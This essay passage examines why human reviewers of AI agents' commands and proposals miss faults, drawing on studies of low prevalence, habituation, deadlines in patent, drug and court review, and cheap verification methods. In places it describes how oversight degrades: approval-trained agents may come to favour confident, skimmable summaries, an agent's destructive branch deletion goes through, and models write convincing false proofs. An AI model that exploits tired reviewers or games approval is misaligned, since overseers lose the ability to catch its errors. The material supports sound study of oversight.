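Dangerous commands are far rarer in ordinary use than in the game, which gives reviewers another reason to miss them. People searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first visual search experiment on this effect, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

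Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect of rarity on specialists doing their real job. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital, keeping the share of cancers at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, which shows that those seven were visible and that the radiologists could recognise them.

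Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, separates the ability to tell good from bad from the willingness to raise an alarm. Suppose each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. For acceptable proposals the impressions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For faulty ones the mean is $d'$, so a larger $d'$ means a more discerning reviewer. The reviewer refuses anything above a threshold $k$. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

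$$\text{miss rate} = \Phi(k-d'), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = 1-\Phi(k).$$

If a share $p$ of proposals is faulty, a miss costs $C_M$ and a false alarm costs $C_F$, the cheapest threshold on average is

$$k = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{(1-p)\,C_F}{p\,C_M}.$$

For a reviewer with $d' = 2$ who treats misses and false alarms as equally costly, the best threshold is 1 when half of the proposals are faulty, and the miss rate is 16%. When only 1% are faulty, the best threshold rises to about 3.3 and the miss rate to 90%, although the reviewer is just as discerning. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold should go back to 1. A reviewer who still treats the two errors as equally costly will set it much too high.

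Real searchers move their thresholds in this direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets produced a large shift in the threshold (1.8 standard deviations) but no reliable change in the ability to detect a target. Professionals and novices didn't differ significantly. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of possible publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

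The mammogram study doesn't fit the threshold account perfectly. If only the threshold had moved, a rise in misses from 12% to 30% should have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%. They fell only to 20%, and that change was not statistically significant. The radiologists may also have been less able to tell cancer from healthy tissue in the clinic, or reading in a laboratory may have differed in other ways.

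Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that no target was present, which reinforces the expectation that targets are rare. Users of coding agents get similar feedback each time they approve a command and it works without causing harm.

The visual search experiments are an imperfect comparison for command approval. In most of them, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, while dangerous commands may be much rarer. Understanding a command also takes different skills from finding a shape in an image.

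The effect is hard to remove by asking people to search more carefully. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. The paper's experiments reduced misses by mixing in known targets, as seeded tests do, but mainly for targets that resembled the known ones.

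### What repetition adds

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of people who saw computer warnings repeatedly. They measured repetition suppression, a drop in the brain's response to an image it has already processed. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on warnings, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

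Two seconds may be enough for a message that someone has already read. But a permission prompt looks the same each time while the command inside it changes, so a user who has learned to recognise the box may never read the command.

Habituation isn't inevitable, however. The clinicians Ancker and colleagues studied kept accepting newly introduced reminders as readily as before, so how often prompts contain new information may matter more than how long people have been seeing them.

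Varying the look of prompts may slow habituation, but reviewers will still expect commands to be safe because dangerous ones are rare. Removing harmless prompts helps with both problems. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and a team can safely eliminate 900 of the harmless ones, the dangerous share rises from 1% to 10%. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the reviewer with $d' = 2$ who uses the best threshold would then miss 54% of the dangerous prompts instead of 90%. That miss rate is still high, and the remaining harmless prompts may be harder to tell from the dangerous ones.

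### Four hundred reviewers on GitHub

Code review takes longer than answering an approval prompt and leaves more evidence. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests on GitHub, made over seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. They split each person's reviews, in order, into tenths and pooled each tenth across reviewers.

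| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Most of the remaining reviews contained comments without a verdict. The rise in approval was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

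Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code deserves more trust. A growing workload may have pushed them towards approval. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely.

There is some evidence that workload led reviewers to approve more of agents' pull requests. The median time between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 in the second, which suggests longer queues. But overload should have made reviewers more lenient with everyone, and they became less lenient with people. In January, the approval rate in the shared projects was 30.7% for agents' pull requests and 37.8% for people's. By June, the rate for people's had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' was about ten points higher. Workload could still be part of the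 explanation if reviewers saved their attention for human colleagues.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with a stable rate wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that reviewers would have kept inspecting as closely if trust alone had grown.

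That argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, even after reading every line. Justified trust would also lead reviewers to inspect less, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time, because the agents were updated over the same period. Experience predicted approval better than the date did. But the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, and each person's experience increases with the date, so the data can't separate the two well. Reviewers who handled several agents became more lenient towards Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, roughly nine or ten points. This is evidence against the explanation that just one product improved, but all of them could have improved.

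If faults became rarer as fast as scrutiny declined, the reviewers adapted well; otherwise, more faults got through. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the code, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which happened. Their data fit a mixture of all three explanations at least as well as habituation alone.

### How oversight can wear down the overseer

Fatigue within a session passes with rest. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents also causes lasting damage.

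The user of an agent has to divide their attention between finishing a task and judging whether each step is safe. Routine decisions encourage quick, automatic judgement, and people don't easily switch to slow reasoning in the middle of a task. As the agent does more of the work, the user knows less about its current state. Over months, the user also gets less practice, and the skills needed to spot a mistake decline. Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare case that needs a person.

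Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat user approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends it. Such summaries and plans make careful review even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues question the view that people will adapt to approval requests as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is under way. They partly agree with those who expect better tools to solve the problem, but note that explanations can increase unjustified trust and that no interface prevents fatigue over a long session. Hossain and colleagues' results support both sides, since fuller prompts cut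 unsafe approvals by up to half but required more time and effort.

The evidence for the different steps is uneven. Several studies have measured quick approval and declining attention. The claim that supervising coding agents erodes skill over months rests more on users' own accounts and on research into other tasks, such as essay writing with a language model. The training loop is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it in a deployed agent. Breaks and rotation can restore attention, but only regular practice without AI is likely to preserve skill, and that practice takes working time even when no one is tired.

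### Interrupting instead of approving

As users gain experience, they seem to rely less on approving individual actions and more on interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

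Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. If they had stopped paying attention, they should interrupt less. Anthropic also warns against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Following the whole task could be a better use of attention, because people can notice that the agent has misunderstood it, which a single command rarely reveals. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people judge overall direction more readily than individual steps.

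Part of the increase in interruptions may come from how Anthropic counts them. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, which Anthropic doesn't count as an interruption. Once prompts are off, the user can only stop the agent by interrupting it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Even they leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

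More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more dangerous actions. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. No one has yet run the planted-command experiment on people who supervise by watching.

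Interruption also works only if the user has time to react. A user can stop a bad rewrite halfway and restore the old files, but a command that deletes branches from a shared server finishes too quickly to stop, so it still needs approval in advance. Such actions may be rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API appear irreversible, although a model made that estimate from individual actions with limited context. A person asked to approve only irreversible actions would see far fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would warrant refusal.

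## What tight deadlines do to review decisions

Alert, well-trained reviewers can still have too little time for a case. Patent offices, drug regulators and appeals courts have worked under this pressure for decades. Rules and outside events have changed how much time their reviewers get, so researchers can compare decisions made with more time and with less. A patent examiner gets fewer hours per application, a drug regulator works towards a fixed date, and a judge loses time to a surge of unrelated cases.

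### Fewer hours for each patent application

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and decides whether an invention is new and not obvious. An application can stay open for years, but the examiner spends an average of nineteen hours on it. The office sets the time allowed by technical field and by the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion reduces it by roughly 10 to 15%, so an examiner at grade 14 has about half as long as one at grade 7.

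Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so lasting differences in strictness between examiners could not produce the result. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group largely at random, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better ones.

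| Pay grade | Hours per application (artificial intelligence) | Rise in grant rate since grade 7, all fields | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, with partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| 14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The office granted 68% of applications overall, so a rise of 10 to 19 percentage points is large. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as a grade 7 examiner.

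Promoted patent examiners seem to have cut back on the slowest part of the job. To show that an invention is obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents, which takes longer than finding one document that already describes it. After promotion, obviousness made up a smaller share of the grounds for rejection, and examiners contributed a smaller share of the prior art listed in the patents they granted. In code review, the equivalent slow work may be tracing how a change affects distant parts of a program.

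Because a higher grant rate doesn't prove that the extra patents were bad, Frakes and Wasserman looked at US patents whose owners had also applied for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices allowed 44% of these patents on average, and the share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by grade 14 examiners than for those granted by grade 7 examiners.

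That gap looks small because it is averaged over every patent an examiner grants. If an examiner goes from granting 60 of every 100 applications to 75, and the share of those grants that both foreign offices would allow drops from 48% to 41%, the number both would allow rises only from about 29 to 31. At least one of the two offices would therefore reject about 13 of the 15 additional patents.

Promotion also brings less supervision, which could make examiners careless even if they had enough time. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which don't formally change who signs off on decisions. They add that carelessness should have reduced all kinds of rejection, but the fall was mostly in the kind that takes the most time. They can't rule out that supervisors informally relaxed their oversight at each promotion.

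Experience alone does not seem to explain why examiners grant more patents after a promotion. Lemley and Sampat had found that longer-serving examiners grant more patents, and the blog Written Description (2014) noted evidence that this was not only because of which examiners stay. But Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while the examiner remained at the new grade. At grade 14, the rate fell by more than 5 points over nine years. The GitHub reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study, by contrast, approved more of the agents' pull requests as they went on. While their hours stayed fixed, examiners seem to have become better at building a case for rejection, until the next promotion took away some of the time they needed to do it.

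Giving patent examiners more time is justified if the extra hours prevent enough bad patents to be worth their cost. A practitioner quoted in IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) objected that nobody could expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000, but more time can be worthwhile without making examination perfect.

### Approvals that bunch before a deadline

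In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies to pay for more reviewers, and in return set target dates for the agency's decisions. The agency now has six months to decide on the most urgently needed drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. In the two decades before the law, it had no such deadlines.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drug approvals clustered just before review deadlines, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems once on the market. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple challenged the robustness of the result the same year. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used data from a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They compared decisions made in the weeks before a deadline with those made earlier or later, and with decisions made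 at the same point in a review before deadlines existed. Decisions again clustered before the deadline, and the drugs approved then had higher rates of market withdrawals, severe safety warnings and safety alerts. They associate these safety problems with tens of thousands of additional hospitalisations, adverse reactions and deaths.

Schick and colleagues challenged the 2008 findings again in 2017, so the link to safety problems is less certain than the bunching of approvals before deadlines. A drug that is hard to assess may take reviewers until the deadline and also cause safety problems later. Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs on their recorded characteristics to reduce this confounding, but matching can't account for difficulties that the records don't capture.

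Data on advisory committees suggest that tight deadlines do their damage late in a drug review, when the agency settles the label and the plan for managing risks. A regulator approves a drug for particular uses at particular doses, with warnings about who shouldn't take it, so a rushed regulator can approve a useful drug on the wrong terms. A reviewer of AI output could make the same kind of mistake by approving a sound database change without asking for a backup first.

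People also rush to meet deadlines that no rule has set. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that December accounted for 18.6% of drug approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. The FDA reports its output for a year ending in September, so an official quota would have produced a different pattern. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators want to finish pending work before the next period starts.

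Drugs approved in these surges had more reported adverse effects, especially in Decembers that followed a slow year. The December drugs weren't chemically more novel, and companies didn't time their applications to arrive for a December decision. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the surges lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but this figure is rough. Reports of adverse effects also depend on how many people take a drug, and the calculation leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

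Reforms that remove waiting or improve the evidence can speed up approval without reducing the time reviewers have to think. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a think tank's summary of newer research on the FDA, argues that regulators can shorten the process without lowering safety.

Software teams' approvals can bunch up before releases, at the ends of sprints and on Friday afternoons. Whether this harms their reviews is an open question, but a team can look for signs of harm by comparing how often it later undoes changes approved in the last hours before a release with how often it undoes other changes. Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly, or holding some approvals from busy periods for a second review before they become final. Holding approvals suits a code change that can wait until Monday better than a repair to a system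 that is already down.

### A flood of one kind of case affects the others

In early 2002 the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 immigration cases. The government's immigration appeals board doubled its output, and many of the people it ruled against took their cases to the federal appeals courts. About three-quarters of the surge went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Caseloads in these two courts rose by more than 40%. Congress created no new judgeships, and the courts have to act on every appeal.

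Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, examined how the surge affected other cases in the Second and Ninth Circuits. He studied civil appeals, such as contract and copyright disputes, in which a losing party asks the court to overturn a trial judge, and used the less affected regional courts for comparison. Three years into the surge, the share of civil appeals that ended in at least a partial reversal or went back to the trial court was about four percentage points lower than expected in both circuits. Before the surge, that share had been about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. Roughly a third of the appeals that would once have succeeded were now failing because of the surge in unrelated cases.

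An increase in weak civil appeals could have had the same effect, but the number of civil appeals declined gently, as it did elsewhere. Immigration cases also bypass the trial courts, so they couldn't have changed the civil cases by overloading trial judges. The drop remained when Huang excluded people without lawyers and cases involving the federal government.

An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit supports his explanation. By 1998 five of its thirteen seats were vacant, and reversals fell. They recovered quickly after the Senate filled four of the seats. Political change is an unlikely cause, because the departures and the new appointments both increased the share of Democratic appointees.

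In the 1990s, Judge Richard Posner suggested that heavy caseloads made appeals courts more deferential. He later wrote that the courts had absorbed the growth "relatively painlessly" and that he had no impression that quality had fallen. Judging by Huang's figures, even an experienced judge's impression may be a poor guide. The courts' official standards could stay the same while judges overturned decisions less often, and few litigants seem to have noticed, since the number of appeals held steady.

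The same thing can happen wherever the same reviewers check both people's work and an AI system's proposals. Suppose the ten reviewers in the running example have 60 hours a day between them. They start with 200 changes a day from human colleagues and spend 15 minutes on each. An agent then adds another 100 changes a day. If the reviewers divide their time evenly, every change gets 12 minutes. Under the formula in which a 15-minute review catches 90% of faults, the miss rate for the colleagues' changes rises from 10% to 16%. A team that tracks only the agent's proposals would overlook this increase.

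This lesson carries over directly because it depends only on reviewers having a fixed amount of time, but the size of the effect does not carry over. Huang warns that courts may absorb some increases easily and then reach a tipping point, and that he can't tell from his data whether judges, clerks or procedures produced the change. He suggests protecting high-priority cases with a separate track, and adds that the cases moved needn't be the ones causing the surge. A software team could likewise reserve some reviewers for changes to payments or passwords, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

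### Which way the errors move

Hurried examiners granted more patents, and overloaded appeals courts let more trial decisions stand. Both outcomes took less work than the alternative. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse is supposed to grant it. A grant needs almost no justification, while even a vague rejection takes longer to write and makes more work later, because the applicant will probably answer it. An appeals court can often affirm in a few lines, but a reversal usually needs a researched opinion.

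Drug regulators are a less clear case, because they could also meet the deadline by rejecting a drug. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators lean towards approval because the public can count approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear, and because companies and patient groups push for new drugs. But their data don't include the dates of rejections, which may surge in December too. The data therefore show more approvals at busy times, and more harm from those approvals, but they don't show that haste led regulators to approve a larger share of applications.

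When reviewers are rushed, the default decision affects which errors they make and who bears the consequences. In the running example, reviewers spend 3.6 minutes on each proposal. If they approve every proposal in which they find no fault, they let through about 5.8 of the 10 faulty ones. If they instead had to refuse every proposal they hadn't confirmed as sound, and confirming a sound proposal took as long as finding a fault, they would refuse about 570 of the 990 acceptable ones and let few faulty ones through.

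Blame also affects review decisions. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see a missed deadline, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and emerges slowly, if at all. A developer who refuses an agent's command delays their own work immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may come weeks later and fall on someone else. An organisation that punishes reviewers for harm but not for delay should expect unnecessary refusals rather than bad approvals.

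Deferring under pressure is sometimes the right choice. Huang notes that appeals courts have an advantage over trial judges partly because they have more time to think. A court that loses this time may introduce new errors if it keeps intervening as often. Similarly, someone with two minutes to rewrite an agent's code could make it worse. The comparison with courts is imperfect, though, because a trial judge is a neutral official who has heard both sides, whereas a coding agent is trained to finish the task and may have misunderstood what the user wanted. A reviewer who can't judge an irreversible command in time can also leave it waiting, but appeals judges with a full docket can't postpone a decision indefinitely.

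### Time pressure when people check AI output

Experiments with AI tools are smaller and less consistent. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites several earlier studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on outside tools. In its own experiment, 40 people built web applications with any AI tools they liked, half with a one-hour limit and half with a four-hour limit. The experiment was meant to validate a new measure of reliance by checking that it was higher for the one-hour group, so it assumed that time pressure increases reliance. It also measured how much people relied on AI, not how many of its mistakes they caught.

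*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, describes earlier work that found the opposite: people with more time were more likely to abandon their initial decision and accept the AI's recommendation. This may be because they had already made up their minds, so keeping their decision took no time, while considering the AI's advice did. Someone facing a permission prompt usually has no earlier decision to fall back on, and the quickest way to continue is to accept.

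Extra time may not help by itself. In the *Raising the Stakes* (2025) experiment, people deliberated longer when more depended on the answer, yet they tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. This was a trend rather than a firm result.

People may also hurry without any deadline because they think the AI rarely makes mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a worker should check AI output. In a simple version, a share $p$ of proposals is faulty, a missed fault costs $C_M$, a minute of review costs $w$, and a review of $r$ minutes misses a share $e^{-\kappa r}$ of faults. The expected cost of a proposal is then

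$$w\,r + p\,C_M e^{-\kappa r},$$

and the cheapest review time satisfies

$$p\,e^{-\kappa r} = \frac{w}{\kappa\,C_M}.$$

The left side is the share of all proposals that are faulty and get through, and the right side doesn't depend on $p$. If the proposer improves, a reviewer who knows it should therefore spend less time on each proposal and let through as many faults as before. Suppose the optimal review time is 15 minutes when 1% of proposals are faulty, and that this lets through one fault per 1,000 proposals. If the proposer makes half as many faults, the optimal time falls to about 10.5 minutes, and one fault per 1,000 still gets through. A reviewer who wrongly believes the proposer has improved this much will also stop at about 10.5 minutes, but will let through two faults per 1,000.

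A deadline changes the result only if it is shorter than the time the reviewer would have chosen. Carpenter and colleagues compare it to a university rule that limits professors to 30 minutes per essay when marking, which makes a large difference to a professor who takes an hour but none to one who takes 15 minutes. When a deadline does cut reviews short, a better proposer reduces the harm. With 3.6 minutes per proposal, halving the number of faults also halves the number that get through, from about 5.8 to 2.9 per 1,000.

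These results depend on the first minutes of a review catching the most faults. *Counting the Bandages* shows that the rule for checking time fails with other detection curves. The paper tests its predictions about checking time and over-trust on AI reviewers, whose error information is easier to control, so the predictions still need to be tested on people.

Deadlines can also displace group review. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), participants described producing material faster than they could evaluate it as a group, and collective reading was the first activity they put off. Of 33 logged uses of AI, the teams recorded accepting one output, modifying five and rejecting none, and recorded no outcome for the other 27. Someone may have read some of those 27 outputs carefully without recording it, and the sprint had no comparison group with more time. Partway through its task,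 one team abandoned a method of challenging the AI's answers because it didn't work well in the time available. Another decided after about half an hour not to use AI to design its experiment, the one stage where it could not have recovered from a wrong answer.

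## When checking is cheaper than proposing, and when it is not

If ten reviewers have 3.6 minutes for each proposal, they are badly overloaded when a careful check takes 15 minutes and have time to spare when it takes two. How long a check takes depends heavily on what the proposer submits. Anyone with a computer can confirm two factors of a number by multiplying them, even if finding them took months of computing. By contrast, judging a research plan can take longer than writing one.

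### The cost ratio

The *cost ratio* is the cost of checking a proposal to a stated standard divided by the cost of producing it. Both costs can be in minutes, tokens or money. If a proposer takes $g$ minutes per proposal and a careful review takes $v$ minutes, the number of reviewers who can keep up with one proposer is

$$\frac{v}{g}\times\frac{h_P}{h_R},$$

where $h_P$ is the number of hours a day the proposer runs and $h_R$ the number of hours a day each reviewer spends on review. Suppose the AI system in the running example runs around the clock. Its 1,000 proposals a day then arrive one every 1.44 minutes. With 15-minute reviews, the cost ratio is about 10.4. The reviewers work six hours to the system's 24, so the team needs four times that number, the same 42 people as before.

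If the system doubles its speed, the team needs 84 people, even though each review is no harder. If each proposal comes with a certificate that cuts the review to 1.5 minutes, five people are enough.

An AI reviewer can keep up with an AI proposer more easily than a person can. When both run on the same kind of model, faster chips and cheaper tokens help them equally, so the ratio of review cost to proposal cost stays the same. If a coding agent uses 500,000 tokens to write a change and the AI reviewer uses 50,000 to check it, reviewing every change adds 10% to the bill, whether the agent writes ten changes a day or ten thousand.

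Any reviewer can lower the ratio by reading less, so a cheap check is worth having only if its miss rate is also acceptable.

### Freivalds' test

For some tasks, a reviewer can have a very cheap check and a proven limit on its miss rate. Suppose a proposer multiplies two tables of numbers, the $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$, and submits a matrix $C$ as the product. The usual method takes $n$ multiplications for each of the $n^2$ entries, or $n^3$ in all. A reviewer who repeated the calculation would have a cost ratio of 1. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test:

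1. Make a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, tossing a coin to set each one to 0 or 1.
2. Multiply $B$ by $x$, and then multiply $A$ by the result, to get $A(Bx)$.
3. Multiply $C$ by $x$.
4. Reject $C$ if the two results differ, and accept it if they match.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only $n^2$ multiplications, so the whole test takes $3n^2$. Here is a small case in which the proposer has made one mistake:

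$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 8. If the coins give $x=(1,1)$, then $Bx=(2,3)$ and $A(Bx)=(8,18)$, but $Cx=(8,19)$, so the reviewer rejects $C$. If they give $x=(1,0)$, both sides equal $(4,10)$ and the reviewer misses the mistake. Two of the four possible lists expose the mistake, so the miss rate for one round is exactly 50%.

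For matrices of any size, a wrong $C$ passes one round with probability at most 1/2. Let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has at least one nonzero entry $d_{ij}$. Entry $i$ of $Dx$ is $d_{ij}x_j$ plus terms that don't involve $x_j$. Suppose the coin for $x_j$ is tossed last. The other terms then have a fixed sum, and the two possible values of $x_j$ give different totals, so at most one of them makes the entry zero. Each round uses new coin tosses, so the chance that a wrong $C$ passes $k$ rounds is at most $2^{-k}$, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. A correct $C$ always passes.

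Twenty rounds of checking take $60n^2$ multiplications, which is $60/n$ of the number needed to compute the product by the standard method. That is 6% for matrices with 1,000 rows and 0.6% for matrices with 10,000. Faster ways of multiplying matrices narrow this gap, but the ratio still falls as the matrices grow.

The guarantee requires the proposer to commit to $C$ before the reviewer tosses the coins. It also requires exact arithmetic, since rounding can make equal results look different. The limit then holds however cleverly the proposer chose the wrong answer. Checks by language models rarely come with a similar guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people usually judge such checkers by their average performance, which can hide systematic failures that a proposer could exploit.

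### Counterexamples and machine-checked proofs

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, such as one that uses polynomials to send each point in space to another. It states that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

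A reviewer can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with routine algebra. They confirm that the map's Jacobian determinant is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, so no other map can undo it. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. Checking takes a tiny fraction of the effort of proposing, and the reviewer doesn't need to know how the model arrived at the answer.

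A single counterexample can disprove a general statement, but proving such a statement usually takes a long argument, and language models can write wrong arguments fluently. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Petrov and colleagues in which the strongest model wrote confident proofs of about 29% of the false theorems it received. It also cites evidence that AI judges sometimes give nearly full marks to false derivations. It concludes that verification has to come from a source that the prover can't satisfy by agreeing.

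Proof assistants are such a source. In Lean, the most widely used among AI developers, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules, so a persuasive style has no effect on the result. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the proof was in Lean one day later. Thomas Hales and his colleagues spent more than a decade formalising their proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres.

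A Lean proof takes little effort to check partly because the proposer does extra work, spelling out steps that a mathematician would skip. This works well when proposers are fast and reviewers are scarce. A team can require the certificate with each submission and leave the extra work to the proposer.

### What a certificate leaves open

The Lean kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula with the wrong type of number can therefore look familiar but mean something else. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof and show whether its author left a step unfinished, but someone who knows the subject still has to read the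 statement and the definitions it uses.

Specifications for software have the same weakness. Suppose a programmer requires a proof that a sorting function always returns a list in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Companies use optimisation models for tasks such as scheduling deliveries. A solver can prove that a schedule is the cheapest one the model allows, but if the model leaves out the limit on drivers' hours, that schedule can still be illegal. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) presents a set of tests for AI-written models that run properly but may describe the wrong problem. A full audit takes about 25 solver calls, each lasting milliseconds. Across 326 models known to be correct, four public benchmarks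 and a set of synthetic cases, the audit flagged none of the correct models, whereas a simpler test with a tuned threshold flagged 54.9% of them. Every flag comes with a certificate that shows where the defect is.

However, the audit found only 56.1% of the core errors. Running it again wouldn't help much, because Li and Hai prove that some errors in a model escape every test of this kind, however often it is repeated. Each round of Freivalds' test, by contrast, has a new chance of exposing any mistake. A person still has to compare the model with the real problem, but the audit saves them from doing so for models with detectable defects.

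Another example is the agent that set out to delete old branches from a shared server. A quick automatic check could confirm that every branch had been merged, so no work would be lost, but not that the user meant the copies on the server rather than those on their own machine. A certificate can settle the technical part of a proposal and leave the reviewer one short question about what the user wants, which is much better than a page of commands.

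More proposals could come with partial certificates if developers trained models to produce them. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) suggests training models to write out intermediate steps that software can check with little compute, even when the final answer doesn't need those steps. This increases the share of the reasoning that a reviewer can confirm without running another language model. The method depends on software that reliably picks out the claims to check, which is easier for a calculation than for an argument in prose.

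### Code review on a small budget

Most code changes have no formal statement to prove, but a reviewer can refute a change with one failing case. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this makes reviewing a change less work than writing one. Writing a correct change often takes a broad search and many tokens, while finding a fault takes a few good guesses about what might break and a test of each.

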